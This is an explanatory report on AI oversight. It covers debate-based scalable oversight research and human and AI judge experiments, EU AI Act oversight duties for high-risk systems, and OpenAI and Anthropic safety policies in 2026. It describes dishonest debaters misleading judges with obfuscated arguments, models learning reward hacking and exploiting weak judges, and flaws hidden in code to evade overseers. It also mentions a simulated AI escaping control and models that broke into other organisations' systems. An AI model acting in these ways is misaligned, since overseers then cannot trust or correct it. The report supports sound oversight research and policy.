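|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1,024 | 25,800 and 26,200 | 25,800 and 26,100 | Second half |
| 2 | 513 to 1,024 | 13,150 and 13,050 | 13,050 and 13,050 | First half |
| 10 | 699 and 700 | 52 and 147 | 52 and 47 | Entry 700 |

After ten rounds the judge looks up entry 700, finds 47 where the claimant had said 147, and rejects the total. The judge has done ten additions and one look-up, whereas adding the whole list would take 1,023 additions. Doubling the list adds only one round, so a list of a million numbers takes about twenty rounds. An honest claimant will pass this check, because all its sums are correct and the last entry will match the list whichever halves the challenger names. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers.

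The shortcut works because a false total must contain a false half, but many questions do not divide so cleanly. Irving and colleagues imagine two systems debating where someone should go on holiday, one arguing for Alaska and the other for Bali. The system arguing for Alaska objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller can follow this one line of argument without comparing every fact about the two places. But some judgements rest on many weak pieces of evidence taken together, and Irving and colleagues are unsure whether following a single line of argument always gives the right answer in those cases.

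The judge must also be able to see the final piece of evidence. For example, two systems cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if the judge cannot see the coin.

Most importantly, the challenger must be able to find the flaw. In the example, it has to add up each half correctly to know which one is wrong. If a single entry is false and the challenger can only guess, its chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. Irving and colleagues want evenly matched debaters because a much stronger claimant could tell lies that the challenger cannot refute. The method depends on their claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say researchers have to test.

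### What a perfect debate could settle

Irving and colleagues use the theory of computation to estimate how much debate could add to a judge's abilities. A judge working alone can answer only questions she can work out quickly. If an adviser gives her a solution, she can also answer questions whose solutions are quick to check, even when they are hard to find. With an opponent, she can go further. Write *q* for the question, *x* for the claimant's argument, *y* for the challenger's reply and H for the judge's verdict, where 1 means that the claimant wins. The claimant deserves to win if

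there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, H(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1.

The formula means that some argument survives every possible reply. Each further round adds another argument and another reply to the formula, which lets the judge answer harder questions. If the number of rounds can grow moderately with the size of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. These include finding the best move in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

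This result is proved, but only for debaters that play perfectly and a judge who applies the rules without error. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy. In their only formal experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six dots of the image. It was right 59.4% of the time when the dots were random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them. Part of the gain came from making the dishonest debater commit to one false answer in advance. Without that commitment, the judge was right 74.4% of the time.

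### Arguments too tangled to refute

The proof also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In 2020 Beth Barnes pointed out that, without it, a dishonest debater can produce a long argument with a flaw that its opponent has no practical way of locating, even if the opponent knows the conclusion is wrong. Researchers now call this the obfuscated arguments problem. The judge cannot simply side with the opponent, because a dishonest opponent could also claim that a sound argument contains a flaw it cannot locate.

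Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, gave a partial answer by designing rules under which the honest side can win in a manageable number of steps, even against an opponent that takes exponentially more. For a problem of size 50, the honest side might take 50² (2,500) steps and its opponent 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion). The rules cover only a limited class of problems.

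Two years later Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate, which applies more widely. It avoids tangled arguments when a claim is stable, meaning that small errors in its supporting parts do not overturn the claim. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that the method still has two weaknesses. Its guarantee holds only on average, so the debaters might be dishonest on a small fraction of questions. The honest challenger's winning strategy also depends on what the dishonest claimant does, which makes the strategy harder to learn in training.

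Li and colleagues offer new rules that remove both weaknesses for the same class of claims. Their example is an AI system that defends a statistical assumption by saying that most published papers support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and the system says that 66 support the assumption. If there is no such majority, at most 49 papers support it, so the system has misreported at least 17 of the 66. The challenger doesn't need to know which ones. It picks one of the 66 at random and asks the judge to check it, which exposes a lie about one time in four. Sixteen random picks would expose at least one lie about 99% of the time.

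If the system says that only 50 of the 99 papers support its conclusion, one misreported paper is enough to reverse that conclusion, and checking one of the 50 at random would find the error only one time in 50. Li and colleagues therefore let the challenger object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. If the objection is correct, the claimant loses, so it can win only with arguments that have some margin for error.

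The systems need more attempts when the papers themselves are too complicated for the judge and they have to split each one further. With three levels of splitting and a one-in-four chance at each, a single attempt finds the lie one time in 64, so the systems would need about 300 attempts for a 99% chance of finding it. That is still far fewer than the 970,299 lines of argument they would have to follow if every claim had 99 parts.

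Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules can do fundamentally better on these problems if they treat the human judge simply as a source of answers. The new rules don't help with some of the work that overseers worry about most, such as checking that a program is secure. One hidden hole makes the whole program insecure, just as one wrong entry makes the sum wrong, and a challenger that cannot see the hole has to search for it roughly part by part.

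### What happens when people judge

None of these proofs involved a human judge. The experiments with people test much simpler arrangements, and the earliest had no debate. In Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues had people answer difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable AI model. These participants did substantially better than the model alone and better than people without help.

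In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed those data and suggest a less encouraging explanation. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This would produce better results than either the person or the model alone, even if nobody caught the model in a mistake, but the advantage would disappear once the model knew everything the person did. On the factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. This may be because they asked more about the harder questions, but there is little sign that their questioning exposed the model's errors.

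*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer and the judge asks questions. The debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, and the adviser in consultancy had to defend a wrong answer half the time. Judges were more accurate with debate, and many of their errors in consultancy came from the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence.

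Akbir Khan and colleagues found the same advantage in 2024 with AI debaters. Making the debaters more persuasive, without further training, made judges more accurate. But judges who heard from a single adviser became less accurate when it was more capable, because they agreed with it more often whether or not it was right. This contrast is the best reason to hope that debate will keep working as systems improve, since persuasive skill is less help to a debater defending a false answer when an equally skilled opponent is replying.

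Both experiments gave the debaters a text to quote from, which made the judge's task easier than it would often be. Much of debate's advantage disappears if the judge can also read the text, so part of the gain came from debaters finding the right passage. An overseer of advanced AI can usually see the code or the proof but does not understand it well enough. A consultant who is wrong half the time is also an easy opponent, because real AI systems are mostly right and people are therefore more willing to believe their errors.

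Recchia and colleagues tested that more realistic situation by telling people that the AI was usually, but not always, correct. The 2025 preprint of *Confirmation bias* describes an experiment with 192 people and questions that GPT-4 got right 75% of the time. Everyone could chat with GPT-4, but half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading the arguments made people more accurate on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, but not overall. Because GPT-4 was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, a 3-point loss in accuracy on the others would cancel out a 9-point gain on those.

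In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people read long answers from GPT-4 and researched them online. One group also had GPT-4's guidance on how to check its answers, but this gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, would produce this result. It resembles automation bias, but extra effort does not correct it, because people may spend that effort finding support for the machine's answer. The researchers note that they tested only simple methods and that their result provides little evidence about scalable oversight in general.

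Hearing an argument on the other side might correct that bias. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people in five experiments. The topics were little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life, and about half the participants started with a false belief about their topic. In the main debate experiment, each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Neither had a private text to quote.

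| What people used | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, followed by a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| One AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, followed by a group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, followed by a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate alone and from the two kinds of vote were statistically significant, and the other changes were not. Debate therefore moved judges toward the right answers, but they were still wrong 42% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The debate group also had more room to improve because it started 10 points below the group with one adviser. The two groups finished 9 points apart.

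Voting looks like an easy way to improve accuracy, although Carro and colleagues calculated the votes afterwards from people who had judged separately. Discussing the debate in groups did not help, as 63.0% of people were right before the discussion and 62.2% after it. People's confidence was some guide to who was right. Judgements made with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were correct 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgements were that confident. An organisation could accept those verdicts and send the rest to an expert, if it has one.

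### AI systems as judges

Training an AI model takes far more judgements than people can make, so developers often let another model do the judging. If the judge is weaker than the model in training, it faces the same difficulty as a person. Carro and colleagues had several AI models judge their debates, with mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that chance could explain. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is worse than guessing.

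These figures do not show that people are better judges than AI. Before reading anything, the models already got most of the answers right, while the people got fewer than half right. Debate therefore had far fewer wrong answers to correct in the models, and more right answers that it could change to wrong ones.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps an AI judge. A model stronger than the judge solved programming problems and visual puzzles and defended its answers. In the debate version, an equally strong critic said whether it agreed and why. The judge then marked each answer right or wrong, a verdict that a developer would turn into a reward during training. Elasky and colleagues scored the judge separately on right and wrong answers and averaged the two scores, so it could not do well by approving everything.

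The critic raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the criticism. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge checked much less once it had a critic to read, summarising the objection as if it were evidence. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could measure whether both conditions hold before relying on a judge.

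Where debate helped, its main effect was to lower the rate at which the judge approved wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Approving a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a right one, because it rewards the model for faulty work. Further rounds of argument added nothing, and a single criticism gave most of the benefit. In the sum example, every round was necessary. Further rounds may be unnecessary for these tasks because the critic can point directly to the flaw, for example by giving an input on which the program fails.

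Elasky and colleagues measured the quality of the rewards but did not train a model on them. Carro and colleagues summarise two studies that did train on debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less reward hacking than the usual training on an AI judge's verdicts. In the second study, Wells and colleagues found that training with a weaker judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

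Debate might work better if the debaters could concede. In these experiments, each system must usually defend its assigned answer to the end, even after hearing a convincing objection. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) told two models to look for the exact point on which they disagreed and allowed either to change its answer. On difficult exam questions, a weaker AI judge was right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. But the method relies on both models trying to find the truth. The judge nearly always accepts an answer they agree on, so the method offers little protection against two systems that share a mistake or cooperate to deceive.

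### When the gap grows

Most of these experiments compare one judge with one stronger system. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how success changes as the difference in ability grows. They set AI models against one another in four games, each with an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. They measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the opponent's rating is higher by *D* points, the overseer's chance of winning is

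1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*D*/400)).

With equal ratings the chance is 50%, and with a 400-point gap it is about 9%. A model's skill at a particular game can differ from its general ability, so Engels and colleagues gave each model separate ratings as overseer and as opponent, then measured how those ratings rose with general ability.

In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at winning against a given judge. Engels and colleagues consider this promising because it suggests that a good judge can withstand very persuasive debaters. The results were less favourable in the game where the overseer looks for a flaw deliberately hidden in a program. Greater capability helped the opponent more than it helped the overseer, mostly because more capable opponents produced more flaws that worked, not because their flaws were harder to spot.

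Engels and colleagues also calculated what would happen if weak systems supervised slightly stronger ones, which then supervised even stronger ones. Some plans for using AI systems to do alignment research depend on such a chain. Short steps are easier than one long one, but every step has to succeed, so three steps that each have a 90% chance of success have only a 73% chance of all succeeding. The table shows the results for the best number of steps when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

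| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find the flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate, 51.7%, only because guessing succeeds half the time, so the debate helps the judge very little. The other rates are also low, although failure in a game of Mafia is weak evidence about supervision at work.

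These estimates are extrapolations, because Engels and colleagues used models rated from 1,103 to 1,377, a difference of 274 points, and never observed a gap of 400. The models dated from early 2025 or before. The debates covered 20 questions from each of four collections, and no people took part. The estimates are most useful as a warning that a method can work at today's gap and fail at a wider one. A developer can discover such a failure only by repeating the test with each new model.

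### Judges who make mistakes

People also make errors that the proofs about debate leave out, because the proofs assume that the judge answers any small enough question correctly. Small questions can be hard to judge out of context. In a 2020 experiment, William Saunders and colleagues showed each judge a single step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined result was unreliable. The judge in the sum only had to look up a number, but someone judging a dispute over a program might have to assess a line whose meaning depends on a thousand others.

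A few such mistakes may do a lot of damage in training. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied a system that has to learn the right answers from a judge's verdicts. They prove that on some problems, a system that would make only *d* mistakes with a perfect judge makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to *d* × *k* when the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, a system can limit the effect of *k* wrong labels to slightly more than *k* extra mistakes. The debate result describes a worst case, and nobody knows how close real training comes to it. Lechner and colleagues also prove that opposed debaters cannot learn some problems that cooperating ones can, which gives some theoretical support to letting systems concede.

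*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) presents a theory that accounts for human error. A person asks one AI system for details and checks them, for example by making sure that two entries in a conference timetable don't clash. The person accepts the claim after enough checks have passed and rejects it as soon as one fails. More checks catch more false claims but also give the person more chances to reject a true claim by mistake.

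Suppose each check exposes a false claim half the time, and the person carries out each check correctly 98% of the time. If we ignore mistakes that let a false claim through, a person using five checks would accept 3% of false claims and 90% of true ones. With ten checks, they would accept only 0.1% of false claims, but also only 82% of true ones. If the person is tired and carries out 95% of checks correctly, they would accept 77% of true claims with five checks.

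Zhang and colleagues prove that several small checks can meet targets for both kinds of error when one large check would be too demanding, provided each small check is sufficiently easier for the person doing it. Their simulations used only language models, so researchers still need to measure how reliably people do such checks and how quickly they tire.

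## The EU AI Act: a legal duty to have competent overseers

Researchers do not yet know how reliably people can check an AI system's work, but European law already requires organisations to appoint people to do it. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including some in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. It divides responsibility for supervising them between the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

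### What providers and deployers must do

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Providers can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

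Human oversight measures under Article 14 must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so the article does not require a human in the loop for every decision. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

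*Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A hospital whose reviewing doctor has no authority to reject a diagnostic tool's results would break this rule. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system endangers people even when used as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities.

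Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources. It sets no minimum hours of training or practice, no maximum caseload and no test that an overseer has to pass.

### A tool that ranks job applicants

Gaube and colleagues describe a hiring system that transcribes recorded interviews and rates each applicant's fit for the job from 0 to 100. Its developers trained it on 1,000 earlier applicants. Suppose an employer uses it to rank 400 people, and a recruiter then chooses 20 of them to meet. Article 14 lists five things that she must be able to do:

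| Requirement | What it could mean for the recruiter |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies | She knows that it transcribes some accents badly, and looks into scores that seem odd |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that she may accept a score without judging the answers herself |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether the difference between 58 and 62 means anything |
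| Disregard or reverse the output | She can invite an applicant who scored 40 |
| Intervene in the system or stop it | She can halt the process before any rejections go out |

The provider has to make all this possible, for example by showing the transcript next to the score. The employer has to train the recruiter and back her when she invites the applicant who scored 40. It must also tell applicants that it is using the system. Otherwise they might never find out, a risk the European Data Protection Supervisor raises in *TechDispatch 2/2025* (2025).

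Even a well-trained recruiter needs time to check the system's scores. If each recording lasts 15 minutes, watching all 400 would take 100 hours, and she could watch only 32 in an eight-hour day. If she spends that day on the highest scores, she will miss any good applicant the system wrongly ranked near the bottom. The "necessary support" in Article 26 ought to include time to watch a sample of the low-scoring recordings, but the law doesn't specify how much.

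Discrimination is even harder for one recruiter to detect. Suppose that half of the applicants are women, that they are as well qualified as the men, and that 14 of the 20 people on the shortlist are men. A fair process would produce at least 14 men about 6% of the time, so the recruiter can't conclude much. But if five such shortlists together contained 70 men and 30 women, chance would be a very poor explanation, because a fair process would produce at least 70 men only about four times in 100,000.

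Someone therefore has to look at many vacancies together. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term "human over the loop" for a person in this role, who sets the system's objectives and reviews its overall performance. An employer that hires only once or twice a year may have deleted the early logs before a pattern appears, since the Act's minimum retention period is six months.

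### AI literacy after the 2026 amendment

Article 4 is much broader than the high-risk rules because it covers the staff of any organisation that provides or deploys AI. The law defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms (quoted in *AI literacy*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur).

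The original Article 4 required employers to ensure that their employees had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Employers did not have to measure what their employees knew, according to the European Commission's *AI Literacy Questions and Answers*. The Commission later proposed replacing the employers' duty with a task for governments, which would encourage literacy instead of requiring it. Parliament and the member states kept a duty on employers but weakened it.

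The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act from 27 July 2026. Employers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff, taking account of people's experience and how they will use the system. They must make an effort, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this an obligation of means. Governments and the Commission must support employers' efforts, and the Commission must publish practical examples.

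Lawmakers argued that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and especially burdened smaller companies. That concern is reasonable for a shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements, but less persuasive for an employer whose staff rely on AI to reject job applicants. Such an employer will also have to meet the competence requirement in Article 26, which the amendment did not change. Until that requirement takes effect, the weaker literacy duty is the Act's main demand on the people who use such a tool.

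### Later dates and unfinished standards

The high-risk rules were due to take effect for hiring tools and most other listed uses on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's amendment moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already subject to safety rules, such as medical devices, the amendment delayed the rules by a year, to 2 August 2028. An AI aid for colonoscopy would probably come under the later date.

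Lawmakers delayed the rules mainly because the harmonised technical standards were late and many countries had not yet set up authorities to enforce the rules. A harmonised standard turns a general legal requirement into specific technical ones, and authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the law. Without one, a provider must decide for itself what it means for people to oversee a system "effectively" or to "properly understand" its limits.

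The Commission had wanted the duties to begin only once the standards and other support were ready. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, so companies now know when the duties begin, but the standards could still be late. The amendment calls on the Commission to have the standards in place "in due time" but sets no deadline.

A vendor that lawfully sold at least one copy of a system before the rules start can also keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Redesigning the display to help overseers might end this exemption, which gives vendors a reason not to improve a poor display. The exemption matters less for systems that their developers rebuild every few months.

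An employer needs to know applicants' ethnicity to check whether a tool treats ethnic groups differently, but data protection law normally makes that data difficult to use. The amendment could help employers find discrimination by letting deployers use such data for these checks under strict conditions, when no other data would do, but it does not oblige them to check.

Under draft guidelines from May 2026, an employer also cannot take a system out of the high-risk class simply by adding a person to the process. Otherwise, the employer could avoid the duty to make the recruiter a competent overseer just by having her sign off on decisions. A system on the Act's high-risk list can still avoid that class if it poses no significant risk, but its provider must document that assessment before selling the system, and authorities can ask to see it.

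### Do overseers correct biased advice?

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, tested one of the law's main assumptions. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment on whether 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany would correct an AI system that favoured applicants by gender and nationality.

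The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. The applicants did sums for five minutes and played a game in which they borrowed money and chose how much to repay. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose which person in each pair to hire for the sums or lend money to. The professionals knew each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and score on a questionnaire that stood in for an interview. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

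Some professionals chose alone, while others had advice from one of two AI systems that predicted performance. The "generic" system used all six characteristics and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The "fair" system ignored gender and nationality. The researchers explained the difference and warned those using the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

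| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 460 | 474 | 477 |
| Effect of gender on their choices | Favoured women | No gender bias | Favoured men |
| Effect of nationality | Favoured Germans | Bias not reduced | Favoured Germans |

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one, and neither influenced them much. Even when the system rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These small shifts still turned an average preference for women into one for men.

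Gaudeul and colleagues therefore do not blame automation bias. They found that professionals tended to distrust the advice, and overrode the fair system partly to choose the kind of applicant they already preferred. Both Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. Most participants would have earned more by following either system throughout than they did by making their own choices. They were also not specifically sceptical of the discriminatory part of the advice.

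This is a problem for Article 14, which deals with automation bias by requiring that overseers can remain aware of it. The professionals knew that the generic system took gender into account, but they followed it as readily as the system that did not. The warning was clearly not enough, though it may have helped somewhat. The experiment had no group that used the generic system without a warning for comparison.

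Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest another obstacle, which is that they saw themselves as representing their employer and would put the company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Even if an employer gives such people the authority to reject a score, they may rarely use it against what they think the company wants.

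The experiment was much simpler than real hiring. Nobody met an applicant, the job was adding numbers, and the AI was a small statistical model. Participants also received no training in overseeing it, so the result shows how experienced professionals behave by default. Training under Article 26 might help them do better.

Other studies show that people err in different ways when they use AI recommendations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which a score did not make people's decisions more accurate and sometimes widened the racial disparity in them. It also cites work in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI, and judges in Kentucky followed a risk tool's recommendations at first but then returned to their old habits. A policy brief by Walter (2023) cites an online experiment in which participants could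 not identify and improve incorrect recommendations.

The experiment *No Thoughts Just AI*, cited in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), reports that biased recommendations from language models alter people's hiring decisions. Overseers who follow an AI system too readily need different training from those who ignore it, and an employer can't tell which kind it has without measuring how they respond to the system's recommendations.

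### Green's criticism and the replies

Green (2021), a policy scholar at the University of Michigan, argued before the AI Act became law that rules requiring people to oversee algorithms are misguided, because studies show that people often cannot do what the rules expect. In his view, such rules do harm by legitimising flawed systems. An agency that wants to use a questionable algorithm can answer its critics by adding a human reviewer. If the reviewer can't catch the algorithm's errors, the public gets a false sense of security, and the agency and its supplier can blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

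Green told the Financial Times in 2025 that overseers also fail because they have many cases to review on a tight schedule (quoted in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

He proposes to make institutions responsible instead. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify doing so and produce evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. Saying that a person checks every decision would not be enough. The public would then review the agency's justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only with democratic approval.

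*Better Together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, argues that oversight serves accountability and empathy as well as catching errors. An applicant with a gap in her employment history may want to explain it to someone who can understand and answer for the decision, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. This is a good reason to keep people involved, but it does not answer Green's complaint that their presence makes a bad system look safe. Their involvement also helps only if they have time to listen and authority to change the result.

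Another reply to Green's criticism is that the Act does not rely on overseers alone. Providers must also manage risks and meet requirements on data and accuracy, and under Article 14 oversight is particularly important for the risks that remain after those measures. The criticism is strongest where the other measures are weak or nobody checks them.

His alternative is also harder to apply to private companies, since few people would expect the public to vote on every employer's hiring software. The demand for evidence is easier to apply to them. Walter also demands evidence, but without requiring democratic approval, and would use human overseers only where they have proved effective for the case in question. He also wrote that the Act gave no consideration to human error in supervision. That is an overstatement for the final text, which mentions automation bias but does little more to address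 it.

The Joint Research Centre has moved some way towards Green's position. In the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), it recommends moving from individual oversight to an integrated system that addresses both human and AI biases. The researchers would keep individual overseers but no longer assume that they are the safeguard. Employers would continuously monitor the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and show decision-makers data on their own performance.

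### Whether the law keeps pace

On paper, the Act requires most of what overseers need, including knowledge, authority, support and the means to intervene. Unlike AI companies' voluntary promises, it is binding. Its main weakness is that it requires no evidence that the overseer can find errors. An employer can call a recruiter competent to oversee an AI system without counting her shifts or testing how she handles simulated faults, as regulators do for reactor operators.

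Without a test, companies tend to produce paperwork. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, companies point to an organisational chart and assume it proves human oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist can establish that the recruiter has a stop button and has attended a course, but not that she would notice a wrong score.

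An employer could test whether a recruiter catches the AI system's errors by planting wrong scores among ordinary ones. Suppose it planted 20 and the recruiter caught 14. Her true detection rate would probably lie between 46% and 88%, so 20 cases are too few to show whether she catches most errors. With 200 planted cases and the same success rate, the range would narrow to about 63% to 76%. The employer would also have to count how often she rejected correct scores, and repeat the test after a major update. That is a lot of work for a small company, but a provider could run the test once with many recruiters and publish the result. The unfinished standards would be a good place to require such a test.

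AI is developing quickly relative to these deadlines. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will grow sixteenfold during the 16-month delay for hiring tools. The time horizon is measured on software tasks, so it is weak evidence of how quickly hiring tools are changing. But it suggests that employers could be using very different systems by the time they have to show that anyone can oversee them.

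The wording of Article 14 should last longer than the Act's dates, because it ties oversight to a system's autonomy and names no particular technology. But the high-risk list generally leaves out ordinary software development, so a company whose programmers supervise a coding agent usually has only the weak literacy duty, even though people have handed over more work to agents in coding than in any other field.

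Agents also fit poorly with the way organisations usually arrange oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that the standard arrangements, with a person in, on or over the loop, were designed for systems that classify something and hand the result to a person. The hiring system in the example works like that, since it produces a score and the recruiter decides what to do with it. An agent might search for candidates, write to them, schedule interviews and reject people before the recruiter looks at anything. She could still press the stop button, but only if she noticed that something was wrong. The employer could require her approval before each rejection, which would formally restore her control but leave her with hundreds of requests to approve.

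## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026: safety thresholds, incidents and pauses

The company that develops an AI model decides whether to train and release it. The EU AI Act gives the European Commission some powers over developers of the most capable models, but developers mostly follow their own policies on when to hold a model back. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, both had such policies in 2026. Both also stopped parts of their work that summer, after their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems.

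### Safeguards first

Both policies began by promising that if a model could do a specified dangerous thing, the company would have certain safeguards in place before going further. For example, a company might test each new model for the ability to help an untrained person make a biological weapon. If a model has that ability, the company can't release it without safeguards such as filters that block such requests and security that keeps thieves from copying the model. People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on such a promise, because it requires little of the company until a test finds the ability. The company also makes the promise before it has a finished product to sell.

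The promise protects people only if the threshold comes before the point where harm starts, the tests detect the ability in time, and someone acts on the result.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI's leaders, oversees the framework and recommends safeguards.

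Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, included an unconditional pledge to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic removed that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Security Careers Help's *Anthropic abandons core AI safety promise*, which relays reporting by TIME, Anthropic now commits to delaying development only if it considers itself the leader in AI and believes the risk of catastrophe is significant. It also promises to be more open about risks and to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts.

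Both conditions have to hold, so the new policy would not oblige Anthropic to stop if it judged a model very dangerous while a rival was slightly ahead. The usual defence of such a condition is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones will build the same model anyway. But every company can say that about the others, and if they all do, none of them has to stop first. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* adds public goals for security, safeguards, policy and alignment (making sure that models do not cause harm of their own accord). Outsiders can use these goals to see whether Anthropic is falling behind, but the company can miss a goal and keep training.

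### From High to Critical in seven months

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical.

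A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and develop working attacks on them, at every level of severity, without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

OpenAI combined automated tests with assessments by experts. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark of attacks on known flaws, but OpenAI was concerned that some of the material might have been in the model's training data. So it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had been made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. When experts tested it on a hardened browser and operating system, it produced working attacks on both. Overseers have to keep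 renewing tests like these, because they can't learn from a perfect score how much more the model could have done.

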